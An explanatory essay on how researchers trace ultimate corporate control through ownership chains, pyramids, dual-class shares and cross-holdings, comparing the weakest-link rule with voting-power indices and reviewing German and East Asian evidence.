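# Tracing ultimate control through ownership chains and pyramids

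## How a chain of companies separates control from profit

A share in a company normally carries a claim on part of the profits and a vote. An owner's cash-flow rights are the part of the profits that the owner can claim, directly or through other companies. Control rights are the power to decide what the company does, and researchers usually measure them by votes at shareholder meetings. In the simplest company, someone with 10% of the shares receives 10% of whatever the company pays out and casts 10% of the votes. These percentages can differ once companies own shares in other companies. Ownership tracing follows such holdings upwards to find out who ultimately controls the votes and who has a claim on the profits.

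Shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the executives and makes the large decisions. Delaware is the usual reference for American rules because more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies have their legal home there, according to Quinn (2026), *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts the board in charge of managing or directing a corporation's business, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The Delaware Code's *Voting rights of stockholders; proxies; limitations* gives each share one vote unless the charter provides otherwise. Some major transactions need the shareholders' consent as well as the board's, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains, but a vote matters mostly because it helps decide who sits on the board.

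Suppose the shareholder is itself a company. Its board decides how to vote the shares the company holds, so whoever controls the board controls all of those votes, including votes on shares bought with other investors' money. But the profits on the shares belong to all the holding company's owners in proportion to their stakes.

Researchers draw these arrangements as a graph, with a dot for each person or company and an arrow, called a link, from each owner to each company in which it holds shares. A number beside each link gives the size of the stake, though sometimes two are needed, one for votes and one for capital. Following the links backwards from a company leads through its owners, their owners and so on to the ultimate controller, a person or body that nobody else controls.

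### Why tracing began

Modern interest in the question goes back to the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, Berle and Means (1932) wrote that an investor in a modern corporation surrenders wealth to the people who control the corporation, and may become "merely recipient of the wages of capital". Means (1931) had published the statistics behind this in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, which argued that economists had failed to distinguish between having an interest in an enterprise, having power over it, and managing it. For example, a child who inherits a business has the interest, while the child's guardian has the power. On this account, control of a company lies, for practical purposes, with whoever actually has the power to select its board, or a majority of it.

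Means then sorted the 200 largest American corporations outside finance by who controlled them. At the end of 1929, these companies held nearly half of all corporate wealth outside finance. Management controlled 44% of them, which held 58% of the group's wealth. Their shareholders were so scattered that the existing managers chose the committee to which shareholders signed over their votes, and could in effect name their own successors. The largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad, for example, owned about a third of one percent of it. In another 21%, someone with only a small part of the ownership held control through a legal device, such as a chain of holding companies. Only 11% had a person or small group that owned half or more of the company. These figures are rough because Means had reasonably reliable information on nearly two-thirds of the companies, and placed some of the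 others by what he called general "street knowledge".

The 1931 article also contains an early form of tracing. Where one corporation held a dominant minority stake in another, Means distinguished the second company's immediate control from its ultimate control, which depended on who controlled the first. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1998), in *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, traced control systematically for large firms in 27 wealthy economies. When a major shareholder was a company, they looked up that company's major shareholders, and repeated the step until they reached the top. They found that companies without a dominant owner were much rarer outside the United States and Britain than readers of Berle and Means had assumed. Critics have also questioned Berle and Means's account of the United States. Cheffins and Bank, in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, surveyed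 the historical research and acknowledged that American ownership varies, but still judged the separation of ownership and control an appropriate starting point for the United States.

All of this work assumed that humans filled the boards and the managers' offices, whoever owned the shares. That assumption has begun to fail in a few small cases. An AI agent (software that pursues goals by taking actions on its own) sets prices and hires staff at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that Quinn describes. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a startup whose agents run three small online businesses while a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), by Delaware's Secretary of State and the head of a legal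 AI company, argues for a new type of company that an AI agent would manage day to day. The draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), defines the manager of such a company as an AI agent and describes an AI agent as software that works without routine human supervision. Nobody had introduced the bill by mid-November 2026. Each company would have a single owner, which during the trial period would have to be a legal entity rather than an individual. Finding a human would then require tracing ownership through at least one more link, and it would still be unclear whether that human controlled the company run by the agent.

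### Ana's 7.2%

In a hypothetical chain of three companies, Ana owns 60% of Alder, Alder owns 30% of Birch, and Birch owns 40% of Cedar. Thousands of small investors hold all the other shares, and every share carries one vote.

Say Cedar pays out $1,000,000 in profits. Birch receives 40% of that, or $400,000. If Birch passes the money on, Alder receives 30% of the $400,000, which is $120,000, and Ana's 60% of Alder brings her $72,000. Her cash-flow rights in Cedar are therefore

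0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.072, or 7.2%.

The general rule is to multiply the stakes along a chain. If an owner can reach the company by more than one chain, the products add up: had Ana also bought 5% of Cedar directly, her claim would be 12.2%. The rule describes a claim and not a payment. Birch's board might keep the $400,000 and build a warehouse with it, in which case Ana receives nothing this year but indirectly owns a slice of a warehouse. (Companies that own each other in a circle need more algebra, because the money can go round more than once.)

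Ana's 7.2% share of Cedar's profits can understate her control, because votes don't multiply along the chain as profit shares do. With 60% of the votes at Alder, she can choose its board by herself, and that board casts Alder's whole 30% at Birch, including the 12% that corresponds to the stakes of Alder's small shareholders. If the 30% is enough to choose Birch's board, that board casts the whole 40% at Cedar. Ana could then decide who runs Cedar while outsiders collect 92.8% of its profits. One widely used rule, the weakest-link rule, measures her control by the smallest stake in the chain, which here is 30%.

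Alder's 30% of Birch is not a majority, and in principle the small investors could combine against it. In practice they seldom do, though a dominant minority holder can still get into trouble when the company's own managers turn hostile. Means gives the example of John D. Rockefeller Jr., who had long been in substantial control of Standard Oil of Indiana with 14.5% of its voting stock. When he asked the chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign, Stewart refused and denied him the use of the company's system for collecting shareholders' votes for the next annual election, in early 1929. Rockefeller had to canvass the shareholders at considerable expense. Days before the election both sides were reportedly claiming a majority, and he won with 59% of all the votes outstanding. Means wondered whether someone with less money and prestige could have won with a similar stake. Alder's control of Birch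 looks more secure with 30%, but it also depends on the other shareholders staying scattered.

### Three ways to keep the votes and sell the profits

Working control of the Rockefeller sort depends on the apathy of other shareholders, but some structures secure control without it. In *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000) set aside working control and asked how someone could own only a minority of the claim on profits yet hold control that no takeover or shareholder revolt could dislodge. They described three basic devices: dual-class shares, pyramids and cross-holdings. They showed that each can make the controller's claim on profits arbitrarily small, at least where the law sets no minimum.

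**Dual-class shares** separate control from profit within a single company. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* allows a corporation to issue several classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers. A founder can therefore give all the votes to a tenth of the shares, keep that tenth, and sell the rest to the public, which leaves the founder with 100% of the votes and 10% of the profits. Just over half of the voting shares, or a little over 5% of all shares, would be enough for control. A milder and more familiar version gives one class ten votes a share and the other class one. A founder who holds all the ten-vote shares then needs just over one-eleventh of the company's shares, and so about 9.1% of the profits, to have a majority of the votes.

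After the car maker Dodge Brothers issued non-voting common stock in 1925, neither its preferred shares nor four-fifths of its common shares could vote for directors. The investment bank Dillon Read owned 250,001 voting shares, one more than half of them. By Means's estimate, this investment of less than $2.25 million gave the bank legal control of a $130 million company for under 2% of the money. In a later case, the Swedish company ABB had one class of share with a tenth of a vote and a par value of 50 kronor, and another with a full vote and a par value of 5 kronor. La Porta and colleagues calculated that someone who bought only the second class could get 20% of ABB's votes with 4.46% of its capital. On the same figures, a majority of the votes would take about 11% of the capital. The calculation uses par values, which may not match the shares' market prices or dividends, so it is a better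 guide to the design of the shares than to anyone's actual income.

**Pyramids** separate control from profit by stacking companies, using ordinary shares with one vote each. Suppose the controller owns half of the first company plus one share, the first company owns the same stake in the second, and so on down to the company with the real assets. No one can outvote the controller at any level, but the controller's claim on the bottom company's profits halves with each layer: about 50% with one company, 25% with two, 12.5% with three, 6.25% with four, and 0.1% with ten.

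Suppose the bottom company of a three-level pyramid needs $100 million and nobody borrows. The controller puts $12.5 million into the first company, and outside investors match it. The first company invests its $25 million in the second for a half stake, and new outside investors add another $25 million. The second company then invests its $50 million in the third for a half stake, and outside investors supply the remaining $50 million. The controller has paid for an eighth of the assets but chooses the board at every level, while the outside investors, who put up the other $87.5 million, cannot elect anyone without the controller's agreement.

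A chain separates control from profit only if outsiders own part of at least one company in it. A layer that the company above owns completely multiplies the claim on profits by 1, so any number of such layers leaves the claim undiluted. For the same reason, La Porta and colleagues count a structure as a pyramid only if at least one publicly traded company stands between the firm and its ultimate owner.

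Holding less than half of each company shrinks the owner's claim on profits faster down the chain, at some risk to control. The family of the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing owned 35% of Cheung Kong, which held 43.9% of Hutchison Whampoa, so the family's claim on Hutchison through this chain was about 15.4%. Borrowing also shrinks the owner's share, because bonds and non-voting preferred stock raise money without adding votes. The Van Sweringen brothers used most of these methods together to assemble an American railroad empire in the 1920s. According to Means, their investment amounted to 51% of the capital of the holding company at the top, 8% of the next company down and 4% of the one after that. It was less than 1% of the capital of the Chesapeake and Ohio Railway, and a quarter of 1% of that of the railway's subsidiary, the Hocking Valley. An investment of less than $20 million controlled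 eight major railroads with over $2 billion in assets, although at the second company the brothers relied on a large minority stake rather than a majority.

In a **cross-holding**, companies own shares in each other. Suppose two companies of equal size each own 40% of the other, and a controller owns just over 10% of each. At the first company's meeting, the controller votes just over 10% directly and another 40% through the second company's board, which gives a majority. The same happens at the second company's meeting. Control of each company depends partly on control of the other, but once the arrangement is in place, the outside shareholders cannot break it by voting.

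The controller's claim on profits is calculated without the shares that the two companies hold in each other, because payments on those shares stay inside the pair. Investors other than the two companies hold the remaining 60% of each company's shares. The controller has 10 of those 60 percentage points, so the claim is one-sixth, or about 16.7%. More generally, if a controller has a direct stake *s* in each company and each company holds a fraction *h* of the other, the controller's claim is *s*/(1 − *h*), and control is secure as long as *s* + *h* is more than one half. Raising *h* and lowering *s* by the same amount keeps the majority intact and reduces the claim.

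Bebchuk and colleagues give a real example, the Charoen Pokphand group of Thailand. The group directly owned 33% of CP Feedmill but only 2% of CP Northeastern and 9% of Bangkok Agro-Industrial. Feedmill, however, owned 57% of Northeastern and 60% of Bangkok Agro-Industrial. Northeastern held another 3% of Bangkok Agro-Industrial, which in turn held 5% of Feedmill. Counting the votes held by these companies along with its own, the group had 59% of the votes at Northeastern and 72% at Bangkok Agro-Industrial. Its claims on their profits through the same holdings were only about 22% and 30%. The group's control of Feedmill was weaker, with 38% of the votes. According to one explanation that Bebchuk and colleagues repeat, cross-holdings are popular in Asia because they make it harder to see where control of a group lies.

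The table uses these formulas to compare what each device requires for a controller to hold a secure majority while keeping no more than a given share of the profits. It assumes that the dual-class controller holds all the voting shares, and it again treats exactly half as a majority.

| Largest claim on profits | Dual-class: part of the shares that carries all the votes | Pyramid: levels needed, at 50% each | Cross-holding: controller's stake in each of two companies | Cross-holding: each company's stake in the other |
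|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 2 | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 4 (claim 6.25%) | 5.6% | 44.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 7 (claim 0.8%) | 0.5% | 49.5% |

Pyramids were more common than dual-class shares in the 1990s, although dual-class shares are, on paper, by far the easiest to arrange. Among the large firms for which La Porta and colleagues found an ultimate owner, 26% were at the bottom of a pyramid. Special share classes made little difference on average. An owner needed 18.6% of a firm's capital to obtain 20% of its votes, compared with 20% if all shares were ordinary. Cross-holdings between a firm and the companies above it were rare outside a few countries such as Sweden and Germany.

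The figure for share classes probably understates their importance, though, because it covers only the shares of the firm at the bottom and ignores special classes higher up. For example, Barrick Gold, a Canadian mining company, had one vote per share and counts in the data as a firm with no distortion. But a holding company called Horsham owned 16.3% of Barrick, and Peter Munk, Barrick's founder, chairman and chief executive, had 79.7% of the votes in Horsham and 7.3% of its capital. His stake in Horsham was therefore worth about 1.2% of Barrick (7.3% of 16.3%).

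## The weakest-link rule for finding the ultimate controller

Nobody who studies thousands of companies at once can ask, for each of them, how scattered the small shareholders are or how hard the managers would fight. Researchers therefore settle the matter with a number. They choose a control threshold, usually 10% or 20% of the votes, and treat any holder above it as controlling the company. The search for an ultimate controller then becomes mechanical:

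1. List every holder whose share of the company's votes exceeds the threshold. If there are none, the company is widely held and the search ends.
2. Look at what each holder is. At a person, a family or a state, the search ends.
3. If the holder is another company, list that company's own holders above the threshold. If it has none, it is widely held, and the search ends with that company at the top.
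4. Otherwise, move up to those holders and repeat from step 2.

Tracing control of the car maker Daimler-Benz in the mid-1990s took one step. La Porta and colleagues found that Deutsche Bank had 24.4% of the votes, and that the bank's own largest shareholder, the insurer Allianz, had only 5% of the bank. At a 20% threshold, the search therefore stops at Deutsche Bank, a widely held financial institution. La Porta and colleagues were unsure whether to call Daimler-Benz widely held, since the bank's managers answered to no ultimate owner, or to say that those managers controlled it. They gave widely held banks and widely held companies categories of their own, alongside families, states and a miscellaneous group. They also assumed that every family votes its shares as a block, so their data don't show disagreements within families.

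In practice, the search also ends where ownership records run out, usually at a company not listed on a stock exchange, and the major studies handle this differently. Claessens, Djankov and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings* (2002), had ownership data only for listed companies in eight East Asian economies and assumed that someone unrelated controlled the unlisted ones. That is a large assumption in Korea, where only 14 of the Samsung group's 55 affiliated companies were listed at the end of 1996. Mara Faccio and Larry Lang, in *The Ultimate Ownership of Western European Corporations* (2002), counted unlisted companies with no ownership data as families. Edwards and Weichenrieder, in *Control Rights, Pyramids, and the Measurement of Ownership Concentration* (2009), report that this rule supplied the controller for 265 of the 704 German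 firms in Faccio and Lang's sample. For more than a third of the German firms, "family control" therefore means that the trail ended at an unlisted company. Faccio and Lang offered some justification for the rule in Germany, and it may be reasonable there, but it is still a guess about who controls the unlisted company.

### The smallest stake or the last one

After finding an ownership chain, a researcher has to decide how much control to attribute to the person at the top. The main studies do this in two ways, which later writers often treat as the same.

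La Porta and colleagues measured indirect control by the last stake in the chain. By their definition, a shareholder who controls company B has indirect control over company A equal to the percentage of A's votes that B holds. In a longer chain, each company must control the next, but the sizes of the upper stakes don't otherwise matter. Ana controls Alder, Alder controls Birch, and Birch has 40% of Cedar's votes, so Ana's indirect control over Cedar is 40%. This measure is easy to defend because Birch's board casts that 40% at Cedar's meeting.

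Claessens and colleagues measured control by the smallest stake in the chain, which is known as the weakest-link rule. In their illustration, a family owns 11% of one listed company, which owns 21% of another. They credit the family with 11% of the control of the second company and about 2% of its profits. The same rule gives Ana 30% of the control of Cedar. Claessens, Djankov and Lang (2000), in *The separation of ownership and control in East Asian Corporations*, had already applied it to 2,980 companies, and Faccio and Lang then used it for Western Europe. Edwards and Weichenrieder trace the rule back to La Porta and colleagues. The general approach does go back to La Porta and colleagues, but the definition they printed with their data counts the last stake in the chain.

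The table applies both rules to Ana's chain, to the illustration from Claessens and colleagues, and to two real chains from the previous section.

| Chain | Smallest voting stake | Last voting stake | Cash-flow rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Alder, Birch, Cedar | 30% | 40% | 7.2% |
| Family with 11%, then 21% | 11% | 21% | 2.3% |
| Li family, Cheung Kong, Hutchison Whampoa | 35% | 43.9% | 15.4% |
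| Peter Munk, Horsham, Barrick Gold | 16.3% | 16.3% | 1.2% |

With a single chain, the choice of rule changes the amount of control but not who the controller is, because both rules require every link to pass the threshold. The controller can change when there is a rival. Suppose Ben buys 35% of Cedar from the small investors. La Porta and colleagues give control to the candidate with the largest total voting stake, so Ana still controls Cedar, by 40% to 35%. If we compare smallest stakes instead, Ben is the controller, by 35% to 30%.

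An owner may also reach the same company by several routes. La Porta and colleagues add the votes that a shareholder casts directly to the votes cast by the companies that the shareholder controls. Claessens and colleagues add as well, but they add the smallest stake on each route. Edwards and Weichenrieder quote an example from the 2000 study in which a shareholder has 25% of company A, A owns all of company B, and B owns 50% of A. The shareholder gets 25% directly and another 25% for the route through B, which makes 50%. (Edwards and Weichenrieder object that B's managers, who vote half of A's shares, can never lose a majority vote there. If they fell out with the shareholder, 50% would look like a wild overstatement.)

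Adding up smallest stakes has an odd consequence even without such a loop. Suppose Birch moves half of its Cedar shares into a wholly owned subsidiary. Ana now reaches Cedar by two routes, and the smallest stake on each is 20%. Her total rises from 30% to 40%, although her position at Cedar has not changed.

The rule uses the smallest stake in the chain rather than the product of the stakes because the product measures a claim on profits and can be badly wrong as a measure of control. Three 51% stakes in a row multiply to about 13%, so a 20% threshold applied to the product would classify a company as widely held even though nobody can outvote its owner at any level. The smallest stake, 51%, passes that threshold. The smallest stake is also the highest threshold that every link in the chain meets. Ana's is 30%, so she counts as Cedar's controller at every threshold below 30% and at none above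 it. It also identifies the link where a rival would need the fewest votes to match hers.

These reasons make the minimum seem sensible, but they don't amount to a theory. Claessens and colleagues introduce the rule with an example rather than a derivation. Edwards and Weichenrieder call it ad hoc but grant that it has a practical advantage. Researchers who use it can ignore every stake below the threshold, so it hardly matters that one country makes shareholders disclose 3% stakes and another only 10% stakes.

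### What happens when the threshold moves

Cedar's ultimate controller depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. At 20%, every stake in Ana's chain is large enough, so she controls Cedar. At 35%, Alder's stake in Birch is too small, so Birch counts as widely held and, with 40% of Cedar, is its ultimate controller. At 45%, Birch's stake is also too small, so Cedar is widely held and has no ultimate controller.

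Real companies also switch categories when the threshold changes. La Porta and colleagues wrote that Peter Munk evidently controlled Barrick Gold, but his holding company, Horsham, had only 16.3% of the votes, so they had to record Barrick as widely held at the 20% threshold. At the 10% threshold, it counts as a family company.

Samsung Electronics is a more extreme case, because the threshold affects both how many votes Lee Kun-Hee needs for control and which votes count as his. He held 8.3% of the company directly. He also held 15% of Samsung Life, which held 8.7% of Samsung Electronics, and 14.1% of Cheil Jedang, which held 3.2%. With a 10% threshold he controls both of those companies, so their votes count as his and he has at least 20.2%. With a 20% threshold he controls neither, and only his direct 8.3% counts.

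Lowering the control threshold from 20% to 10% considerably reduces the share of firms classified as widely held. Among the twenty largest listed firms in each of 27 countries, La Porta and colleagues classified 36% as widely held at the 20% threshold and 24% at the 10% threshold. For medium-sized firms, the share fell from 24% to 11%. Among ten medium-sized British firms, the number fell from six to one.

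La Porta and colleagues chose a 10% cutoff partly because most countries required shareholders to disclose stakes of that size, and a 20% cutoff because that is usually enough for effective control. They had some evidence for the second claim, since a family member was chief executive, chairman, honorary chairman or vice-chairman in at least 69% of the firms they assigned to families. But they also described the cutoffs as arbitrary, and Prigge (2007), in *The Performance of Measures of Shareholder Influence*, found cutoffs from 10% to 50% in the literature. Lawyers have recently turned to numerical thresholds too, but *Shareholder Voting Power* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, points out that it is still an open question what stake lets a shareholder dictate outcomes by votes alone.

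How much this matters depends on what the threshold is used for. La Porta and colleagues wanted to know whether widely held firms were as common as readers of Berle and Means believed. Their rules tend to classify firms as widely held, as with Barrick, which makes their finding that most large firms had a controller safer. But the same tendency could mislead someone who wants to know how much control Munk had, or whether a particular company has a controller at all.

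### The case against the rule

Edwards and Weichenrieder made the most sustained case against the weakest-link rule, first in *How Weak Is the Weakest-Link Principle?* (2004) and then in the 2009 article. Some of their objections apply to any rule that uses a threshold. A shareholder with 19% of a company whose other shares are spread among thousands of people probably controls it, yet a 20% threshold classifies the company as widely held.

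Others concern what happens along a chain. They ask the reader to compare an owner who has 26% of a company that has 25% of another with an owner who has 90% of a company that has 25% of another. The owner with 90% wins every majority vote at the company in the middle, while the owner with 26% could lose one. Both get 25% from the weakest-link rule. An owner with 25% of a company directly gets the same 25% as an owner who sits four levels up, with a 25% stake at every level. It is hard to believe that those two are equally secure, because the owner four levels up could lose control at any of four different meetings. (The last-link rule would treat both pairs in the same way, so switching to it is no help.)

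The rule also takes no account of who else owns shares. In the 2004 paper, Edwards and Weichenrieder compare a 21% holder whose fellow shareholders are all tiny with a 21% holder who faces three others with 9% each. The three could join forces and outvote the 21% holder, but the measured control of the 21% holder is the same in both cases. There is no obvious way to divide control among several owners either. Suppose two companies each own half of a third. One of the two has owners with 25% and 75%, and the other has owners with 60% and 40%. The smallest stakes on the four routes are 25%, 50%, 50% and 40%, which add up to 165% of the control of the third company.

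Researchers have simplified cases with several large owners. La Porta and colleagues kept only the largest owner, and pointed out that in 75% of cases the controller was the only large shareholder. According to Edwards and Weichenrieder, the later studies divided control equally among all owners above the threshold. Under that method, a family with 30% and a company with 10% each get half of the control at a 10% threshold, but the family gets all of it at a 20% threshold. Both results are hard to justify. Rival owners are also not rare. Faccio, Lang and Leslie Young found in *Dividends and Expropriation* (2001) that 45.3% of the European firms with a controlling owner, and 32.2% of the Asian ones, had a second owner with at least 10% of the votes.

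Their last complaint also applies outside pyramids. Most of this literature equates control with votes, so 60% of the votes counts as 60% of the control. But a shareholder with 60% wins every ordinary vote and so has, for most purposes, all of the control, along with 60% of the profits. This gap between control and profits exists even in a single company with one class of share, and a researcher who counts votes will miss it. Prigge similarly argues that going from 48% of the votes to 52% surely matters more than going from 80% to 84%, although both add four percentage points.

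As an alternative, Edwards and Weichenrieder used the Shapley–Shubik index, which is the share of all possible voting orders in which a given shareholder's votes turn a losing side into a winning one. For a pyramid, they calculated the index at each level and multiplied the results. They admit that this product is not the true index for the whole pyramid or grounded in a theory of firm ownership. Their measure is therefore ad hoc, like the weakest-link rule, but unlike that rule it takes the other shareholders into account.

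Edwards and Weichenrieder's favourite example is the German company Linotype-Hell. In 1991, Siemens had 33.33% of its votes and a company called Frega had 16.67%. The Siemens family had 10% of Siemens. The bank Commerzbank had 40% of Frega, and three other owners had 20% each. The weakest-link rule takes the smallest stake on each route, so Commerzbank and Frega's three other owners tie for first place with 16.67% each, ahead of the Siemens family with 10%. Edwards and Weichenrieder say that the method of La Porta and colleagues would start from Siemens, the largest immediate holder, and arrive at the Siemens family at either the 10% or the 20% threshold. That seems wrong for the 20% threshold, because the family's 10% stake would not give it control of Siemens, and Siemens itself would be the widely held company at the top. The answer for this fairly simple structure could therefore be Frega's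 four owners in a tie, the Siemens family or Siemens itself. Multiplying the index values gives Commerzbank 5.56%, the Siemens family 4.94% and each of Frega's other owners 1.85%. Edwards and Weichenrieder find this more plausible because it is hard to say whether Commerzbank or the family had more influence.

### Two tests on German companies

Examples like these show that the rule can give strange results, but not how often it does or whether the errors matter. To find out, Edwards and Weichenrieder needed something observable that should depend on control, and they chose the value of a company's shares. A controlling owner can take money out of a company at the other shareholders' expense, for instance by having it buy overpriced goods from a firm the owner holds outright. Investors who expect this will pay less for the shares. An owner who also has a large claim on the profits gains less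 from such dealings, since more of the money would have been the owner's anyway. Share value should therefore fall as the largest owner's control rights increase and rise as the same owner's cash-flow rights increase, and a good measure of control should reveal this pattern.

Edwards and Weichenrieder (2004) studied 97 large listed German firms at the end of 1991. They measured control by votes and by two voting-power indices, Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf, for both the immediate and the ultimate owners of each firm, using the weakest-link rule to trace votes. In 27 firms the largest immediate owner was a company with large owners of its own, so control could be traced further. Tracing barely changed the averages across all the firms. The largest owner's average share of the votes rose from 47.2% to 47.8%, and the averages for the two indices shifted by about one percentage point.

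They then tried to explain each firm's market-to-book ratio, the value of its shares on the stock market divided by the value of shareholders' capital in its accounts. The regressions included the ownership figures and allowed for debt, size, sales growth, industry and several other factors. The Banzhaf index did poorly. Votes and the Shapley–Shubik index mostly gave the expected signs, but they could contradict each other. Where the largest ultimate owner was a widely held German company, more control went with a significantly higher market-to-book ratio under the weakest-link rule and a significantly lower one under the Shapley–Shubik index.

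To choose between the six measures, they checked whether the predictions from one model could explain anything that another had missed. Every model failed at least one of these checks at the 1% significance level. The model with immediate owners' votes failed against all three models that used traced ownership, but its predictions also explained something that the best of those three, the one with the traced Shapley–Shubik index, had missed. For a researcher who traces ownership, these results favour the index over the weakest-link rule, but they don't establish that researchers should trace ownership in the first place.

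The 2009 study was larger and better designed. It covered 207 listed non-financial German firms in each year from 1991 to 1993, for a total of 621 observations. In 251 of these observations, tracing through a pyramid changed the ownership figures. Edwards and Weichenrieder dropped the Banzhaf index and calculated the Shapley–Shubik index in two ways, once with a simple majority and once with the 75% majority that German law requires for mergers and some other decisions. In their regressions, they compared each firm with itself over the three years so that lasting differences between firms could not drive the results. They also allowed for the seats that German employees have on the supervisory board, which appoints the managers, since those seats may limit what even a majority shareholder can do.

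The table gives the main results. The last two columns contain regression coefficients for the logarithm of the market-to-book ratio, and an asterisk marks those that are significant at the 5% level.

| Measure of the largest owner's control | Average control rights | Average excess over cash-flow rights | Effect of control rights | Effect of cash-flow rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate owner, votes | 57.6% | 2.1 points | −1.57* | 1.50* |
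| Immediate owner, index with simple majority | 78.3% | 22.8 points | −0.32 | 0.32 |
| Immediate owner, index with 75% majority | 62.4% | 7.0 points | −0.69* | 0.79 |
| Ultimate owner, weakest-link rule | 51.4% | 8.4 points | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Ultimate owner, index with simple majority | 69.1% | 26.0 points | −0.27* | 0.36* |
| Ultimate owner, index with 75% majority | 51.9% | 8.7 points | 0.64 or −0.70 | −0.32 or 0.59 |

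(The two figures in the last row are for firms where employees had weak and strong rights on the board.)

Taken literally, the first row implies that an owner who gains ten percentage points of the votes and no extra claim on profits lowers the market-to-book ratio by about 15%. Under the weakest-link rule, neither control nor cash-flow rights have any effect. Edwards and Weichenrieder then separated the firms with pyramids from the rest and found that the expected pattern disappeared only in firms with a pyramid, where the rule makes a difference. In those firms, the coefficients were 0.32 for control and −0.37 for cash-flow rights, and neither differed significantly from zero. In firms without a pyramid, they were −1.54 and 1.66, much like the immediate owners' figures.

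They concluded that the weakest-link rule is an unsatisfactory measure and that tracing control through chains does no better than looking at immediate owners. The results support the second conclusion for this sample. Two of the three measures based on immediate owners gave consistent results for firms with and without pyramids, while only one of the three traced measures did. The models differed little in overall fit, each explaining between 46% and 48% of the variation over time.

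However, the sample was not well suited to testing tracing. Edwards and Weichenrieder excluded any firm whose chain ended at an unlisted company with no ownership data, which they say left disproportionately few pyramids. Their method also compared each firm with itself, so it relied on changes in ownership, and few occur in three years. The weakest-link measure varied about four times as much between firms as within them. Immediate votes also worked poorly for pyramids. Their coefficients for pyramid firms were enormous, had the wrong signs, and were based on six observations of two firms.

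Results from elsewhere support the rule better. Claessens and colleagues applied it to 1,301 companies in East Asia and found the expected pattern: share value rose with the largest owner's cash-flow rights and fell as control rights exceeded them. Edwards and Weichenrieder acknowledge this, but reply that nobody had tried other measures of control on the same companies. That is a fair objection, but it doesn't show that another measure would have done better. The rule may have succeeded in East Asia because pyramids there really do separate control from profit, while many German ones serve some other purpose.

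### Does share value reveal who is in control?

Stefan Prigge, an economist at the University of Hamburg, objected to the design of the 2004 test. It judged measures of control by how well they explained share value, which assumes that shareholders' control affects share value in a known way. If a measure fails the test, either the measure or the assumption may be wrong. Research on the assumption is far from settled, and Prigge notes that two other studies using the same approach had reached different results.

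The 2009 study has the same weakness, as some of Edwards and Weichenrieder's own arguments help to show. They point out that greater control might lower share value, because the owner can take more, or raise it, because the owner can monitor the managers more closely. If the two effects roughly cancel out, even a perfect measure of control would have a coefficient near zero. Their comparison of firms with and without pyramids partly avoids this problem, but it assumes that control through a pyramid affects share value in the same way as direct control. They say they know of no reason to think otherwise. Yet their conclusion lists other purposes that pyramids may serve, such as managing joint ventures or moving money between companies when outside finance is hard to get, and those could affect share value too.

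Prigge proposed board representation as a more direct indicator of control. Shareholders in a German company elect members of the supervisory board, which appoints the management board, so a powerful shareholder should have ties to many people on both boards. Using German companies listed between 1997 and 2000, Prigge tested how well various measures explained the board representation of the two largest shareholders. For the largest shareholder, no measure did better than the plain share of the votes. For the second largest, voting-power indices did better than the plain share because they reflect the largest shareholder's strength, but simple adjustments to the share of the votes did just as well as the indices.

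This counts against the claim that votes are too crude a measure, although board seats are an imperfect measure too, since a shareholder may get its way without placing anyone on a board. When Prigge left out the companies with a majority shareholder, every measure failed for the rest, including the plain share of the votes. Birch has no majority shareholder, and its largest holder, Alder, has 30%. On Prigge's evidence, that 30% would be a poor guide to how many of Birch's directors owed their seats to Alder, and Ana's control of Cedar depends on that number.

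## Measuring control when several shareholders compete

Whether Ana controls Cedar depends mostly on Alder's 30% stake in Birch. The weakest-link rule ignores who owns the other 70%, so Edwards and Weichenrieder used a voting-power index instead. They chose the one Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954. John Banzhaf published the main alternative in 1965.

### How much control 30% brings

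A shareholder's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible voting orders in which that shareholder is pivotal. If shareholders vote for a proposal one after another, the pivotal shareholder is the one whose votes bring support above half of all votes.

Suppose Dora and Emil each own 35% of Birch and Alder owns the remaining 30%. No one has a majority alone, but any two holders do. If the holders join a coalition one at a time, the second to join is therefore pivotal, because it completes the majority. Alder is second in two of the six possible orders, so its Shapley-Shubik index is one third, the same as Dora's and Emil's. Its index would still be one third if it owned only 2% and the others owned 49% each.

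Now suppose the 70% belongs to countless small holders, all of whom vote. Alder is equally likely to arrive at any point in the queue. If a fraction *x* of the small holders' shares has come before it, the votes in favour so far are 0.7*x*. Alder is pivotal if 0.7*x* is no more than 0.5 but 0.7*x* + 0.3 is more than 0.5, which means that *x* lies between 2/7 and 5/7. Alder's index is therefore 5/7 − 2/7 = 3/7 = 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. In general, if a single large holder has a fraction *w* of the votes, and *w* is less than half, its index is *w*/(1 − *w*). The only known large holder of the German company Linde had about a third of the votes, and Prigge calculated its index as about 50%, as the formula predicts.

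But small holders often don't vote, and a majority of the votes cast is usually enough to win. If less than 43% of the small holders' shares vote, they amount to less than Alder's 30% of Birch, so Alder always wins and its index is 100%. Above that level, the index is 0.3/(0.7*t*), where *t* is the fraction of the small holders' shares that vote. It is 71% if 60% of those shares vote and 54% if 80% do.

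### Orders and combinations

Banzhaf's index ignores the queue. It considers every combination of the other shareholders voting yes while the rest vote no, and counts the share of combinations in which the holder's own vote would change the result. With Dora and Emil there are four combinations, and Alder decides the two in which they disagree, so its index is one half. (Many researchers rescale the index so that all the holders' figures add up to 100%. Alder, Dora and Emil then have a third each.)

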